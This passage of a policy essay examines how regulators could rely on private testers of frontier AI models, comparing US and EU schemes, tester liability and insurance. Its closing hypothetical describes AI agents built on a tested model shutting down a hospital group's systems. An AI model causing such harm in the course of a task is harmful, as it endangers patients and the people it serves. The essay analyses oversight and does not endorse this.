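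A deficient audit doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from the industry's Center for Audit Quality, adds that inspectors concentrate on selected engagements and risk areas, so the deficiency rates may not represent a firm's work as a whole. But an auditor who signs without enough evidence gives the reader little reason to rely on the opinion, even if it is correct.

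Outsiders can't tell whether the sudden improvement in 2025 reflects better audits or more lenient inspections, because the law keeps the inspection process confidential. EY said it had considered its previous rate unacceptable and focused on improving, CFO Dive reports. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall in EY's rate at 1 in 6,000. It suggests, while acknowledging that this is speculative, that inspections have become more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the PCAOB, has replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, cut its budget and made it shrink its staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private before publication.

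AVERI wants an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of financial auditors. The PCAOB's deficiency rates are a good argument for one, because without inspections nobody would know how often auditors signed off too soon. The 2025 results are a reason to protect such a body from political control. An "auditor of auditors" should at least have to publish how many draft findings it dropped after a challenge, and why.

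### What the regulator has to keep

These four systems suggest that a regulator can delegate a great deal of testing if it keeps six powers.

- Setting the standard. OSHA can leave the testing to private laboratories largely because it decides which test standards count. If the developer or tester picks the standard, a pass may mean very little.
- Seeing the raw evidence. PIP's certifier never looked at its business records. A regulator that sees only a tester's summary repeats that mistake at one remove.
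- Back-checking. PCAOB inspectors reopen finished audits, and back-checks were part of the reform that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. The second tester should be someone else, and the developer shouldn't know which reports it will examine.
- Employing its own technical staff. The FAA had experts and sometimes overruled them, so their objections should go on record and the official who overrules them should have to explain why in writing.
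- Controlling licences. The regulator needs to be able to limit a tester to certain kinds of work or suspend it for a while. If its only sanction is to shut the tester down, it will hesitate to use it.
- Deciding whether to stop a release. A private tester can judge how likely a model is to cause harm, but elected governments should decide how much risk the public has to bear.

Technical staff matter most, because the other powers depend on them.

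### Testing the American and European schemes

No scheme in force or before Congress clearly gives the regulator all six.

| Power | Illinois audits | California IVOs | FRONTIER Act IVOs (bill) | EU notified bodies | EU Code evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Developer writes its own framework | Agency identifies standards | Law sets the goal; tester proposes methods for approval | Law and EU-recognised standards | Code sets the process; developer decides what risk is acceptable |
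| Raw evidence | No express right | When investigating a complaint | On request | Yes | Yes, under formal powers |
| Back-checks | None required | None required | On order, perhaps by the same IVO | When a system appears risky | AI Office can run its own tests |
| Technical staff | Not specified | Not specified | New office of unspecified size | Required by law | 36 in the evaluation unit |
| Licences | None | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
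| Stopping a release | No | No | Only for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | AI Office can restrict a model in serious cases |

Illinois keeps the fewest powers, but it also relies on the report least, since the report gives the developer no protection in court. Customers and politicians there may still take "independently audited" to mean "safe". California will control which organizations may call themselves independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it will not routinely see their findings.

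Among the American measures, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to giving regulators a private tester's report they can rely on. An IVO would have to hand over the evidence, and its responsible officer would have to certify that each report was accurate and left out nothing material. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs had enough capacity and were independent of the industry. That would be a useful check on the licensing office. However, the U.S. House of Representatives text would exempt assessment reports from public-records requests, so outsiders would have to rely on the redacted versions.

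The bill is weaker on stopping a release. Its emergency orders would become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent a repeat of the improvised restrictions of summer 2026, but it would leave no fallback if the Secretary of Commerce refused to act. A developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. The developer could presumably offer a favourable IVO report as evidence, which the Secretary would be free to reject.

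This power would not cover a serious danger that isn't yet imminent. Fathom (2026), which otherwise praised the bill, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps early. One option would be to let the Under Secretary block the release of a new model until the company has carried out an IVO's main recommendations.

The rules for Europe's notified-body system provide most of the powers, but the authorities and notified bodies have not yet applied them to AI. For the Code of Practice, the AI Office's powers are already in force, but it has few staff to use them.

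The White House Accord is the only federal arrangement now in place that calls for outside auditors of frontier developers, and it gives the government none of the six powers. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January, has proposed a framework that comes closer to providing them. As described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, a federal agency would write the standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and developers would need an audit before release. The government's own testing centre would need rebuilding first. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) expects the new Congress to ask how changes in the centre's leadership and staffing have affected its capacity and independence. President Trump could also veto any such law.

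### Should victims be able to sue the tester?

The FRONTIER Act's near-total immunity for licensed IVOs might attract testers who would otherwise fear bankruptcy. It might also make their reports clearer, since testers who fear liability could hedge their findings so heavily that a regulator would learn nothing from the reports.

The objection is that immunity gives testers less reason to be careful. The bill's exception for "willful misconduct" uses the definition in a law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. That definition requires all three of a wrongful purpose, knowledge that the act had no justification, and disregard of an obvious and very large risk. An IVO that skipped an important test to save money would probably still be immune from lawsuits by the people harmed as a result.

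The immunity also, oddly, covers only losses from a catastrophic risk. A tester could still face an ordinary lawsuit over a mistake that contributed to a $5 million loss, but not over one that contributed to a $5 billion loss.

Unlimited liability would do less good than it seems, because testers can't pay for very large losses. Suppose a flaw would cause a $1 billion disaster, and $1 million of extra work would cut the chance of missing it from 2% to 1%. The work would save society $10 million on average. But a tester with $20 million can't lose more than that, so the work would save the tester only $200,000 on average. Since this is less than the work costs, the tester has no financial reason to do it.

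Compulsory insurance would change this. If every tester had to carry $200 million of cover, the same work would save its insurer an average of $2 million, and an insurer that could recognise careful testing would charge careful testers less. The law could cap a tester's liability at the insured amount, so that a mistake wouldn't bankrupt the tester. Insurers might struggle to judge an AI tester's work, for the same reasons that AI risk is hard to price, and premiums would make testing more expensive. The liability cap could start low and rise as the market developed.

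The bill's supporters should also consider that lawsuits force documents into the open. Much of what the public knows about TÜV's eight visits to PIP comes from litigation, and a regulator with few staff could learn a lot from evidence that victims' lawyers uncover.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues support legal protection for auditors who work in good faith, provided they follow established best practices and the protection doesn't leave a "liability gap". The FRONTIER Act's only condition is that the IVO was licensed when it made the assessment. Protection that depended on careful work, backed by compulsory insurance, would serve the public better and should still attract testers.

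### A pass followed by an incident

Suppose a licensed tester reports that a model's safeguards will stop it from breaking into computer networks. Two months after the developer releases the model, agents running on it shut down the systems of a hospital group, causing $10 million of damage a week. The developer blames a customer who set the agents up badly, and the tester stands by its report.

The regulator has to decide how much to rely on the pass. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 similar models, 100 have a serious flaw. Half of the flawed models eventually cause an incident like this, and customers' mistakes lead to one with 1% of the sound models. A careful tester passes 30 of the flawed models and 810 of the sound ones, while a lenient tester passes 80 flawed and 882 sound.

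| Who tested the model | Chance of a flaw before the incident | Chance of a flaw after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | 85% |
| Careful tester, who passed it | 4% | 65% |
| Lenient tester, who passed it | 8% | 82% |

If the report counts as evidence, the regulator can restrict the model within days, because a flaw is still more likely than not even after a careful tester has passed the model. It can then check the tester's records to see whether anyone tried this kind of attack and whether the tested version was the one released, and it can have a second tester examine a stored copy. If that takes one week, the hospitals lose $10 million while they wait. If the customer turns out to be at fault, the regulator lifts the restriction, and the developer has lost some sales.

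Under a presumption, the regulator must first prove that the developer failed to comply. A 65% chance might meet a "more likely than not" standard, though a court would want facts about this model as well as averages. A 65% chance would not meet a "clear and convincing" standard. Gathering better proof might take five weeks and cost the hospitals $50 million. The presumption also gives the developer the same legal protection for the lenient tester's pass as for the careful tester's, although the lenient tester's pass reduced the chance of a flaw by only about a quarter as much.

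If the report is final, the regulator can't act against the model until it has shown that the tester's approval was invalid. If that takes twelve weeks, the damage reaches $120 million. Withdrawing the tester's licence might also invalidate its reports on several other developers' models, so officials would be under pressure to find that the tester had done nothing wrong.

The existing schemes would handle this case differently. In Illinois, the attorney general could seek a penalty if the developer had broken its own safety framework, but the audit law gives no power to take the model offline. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order a new assessment immediately, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model only after finding an imminent risk of harm far worse than the damage so far. The EU's AI Office could demand access to the model, test it and, in serious cases,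 restrict it, if it had enough staff available.
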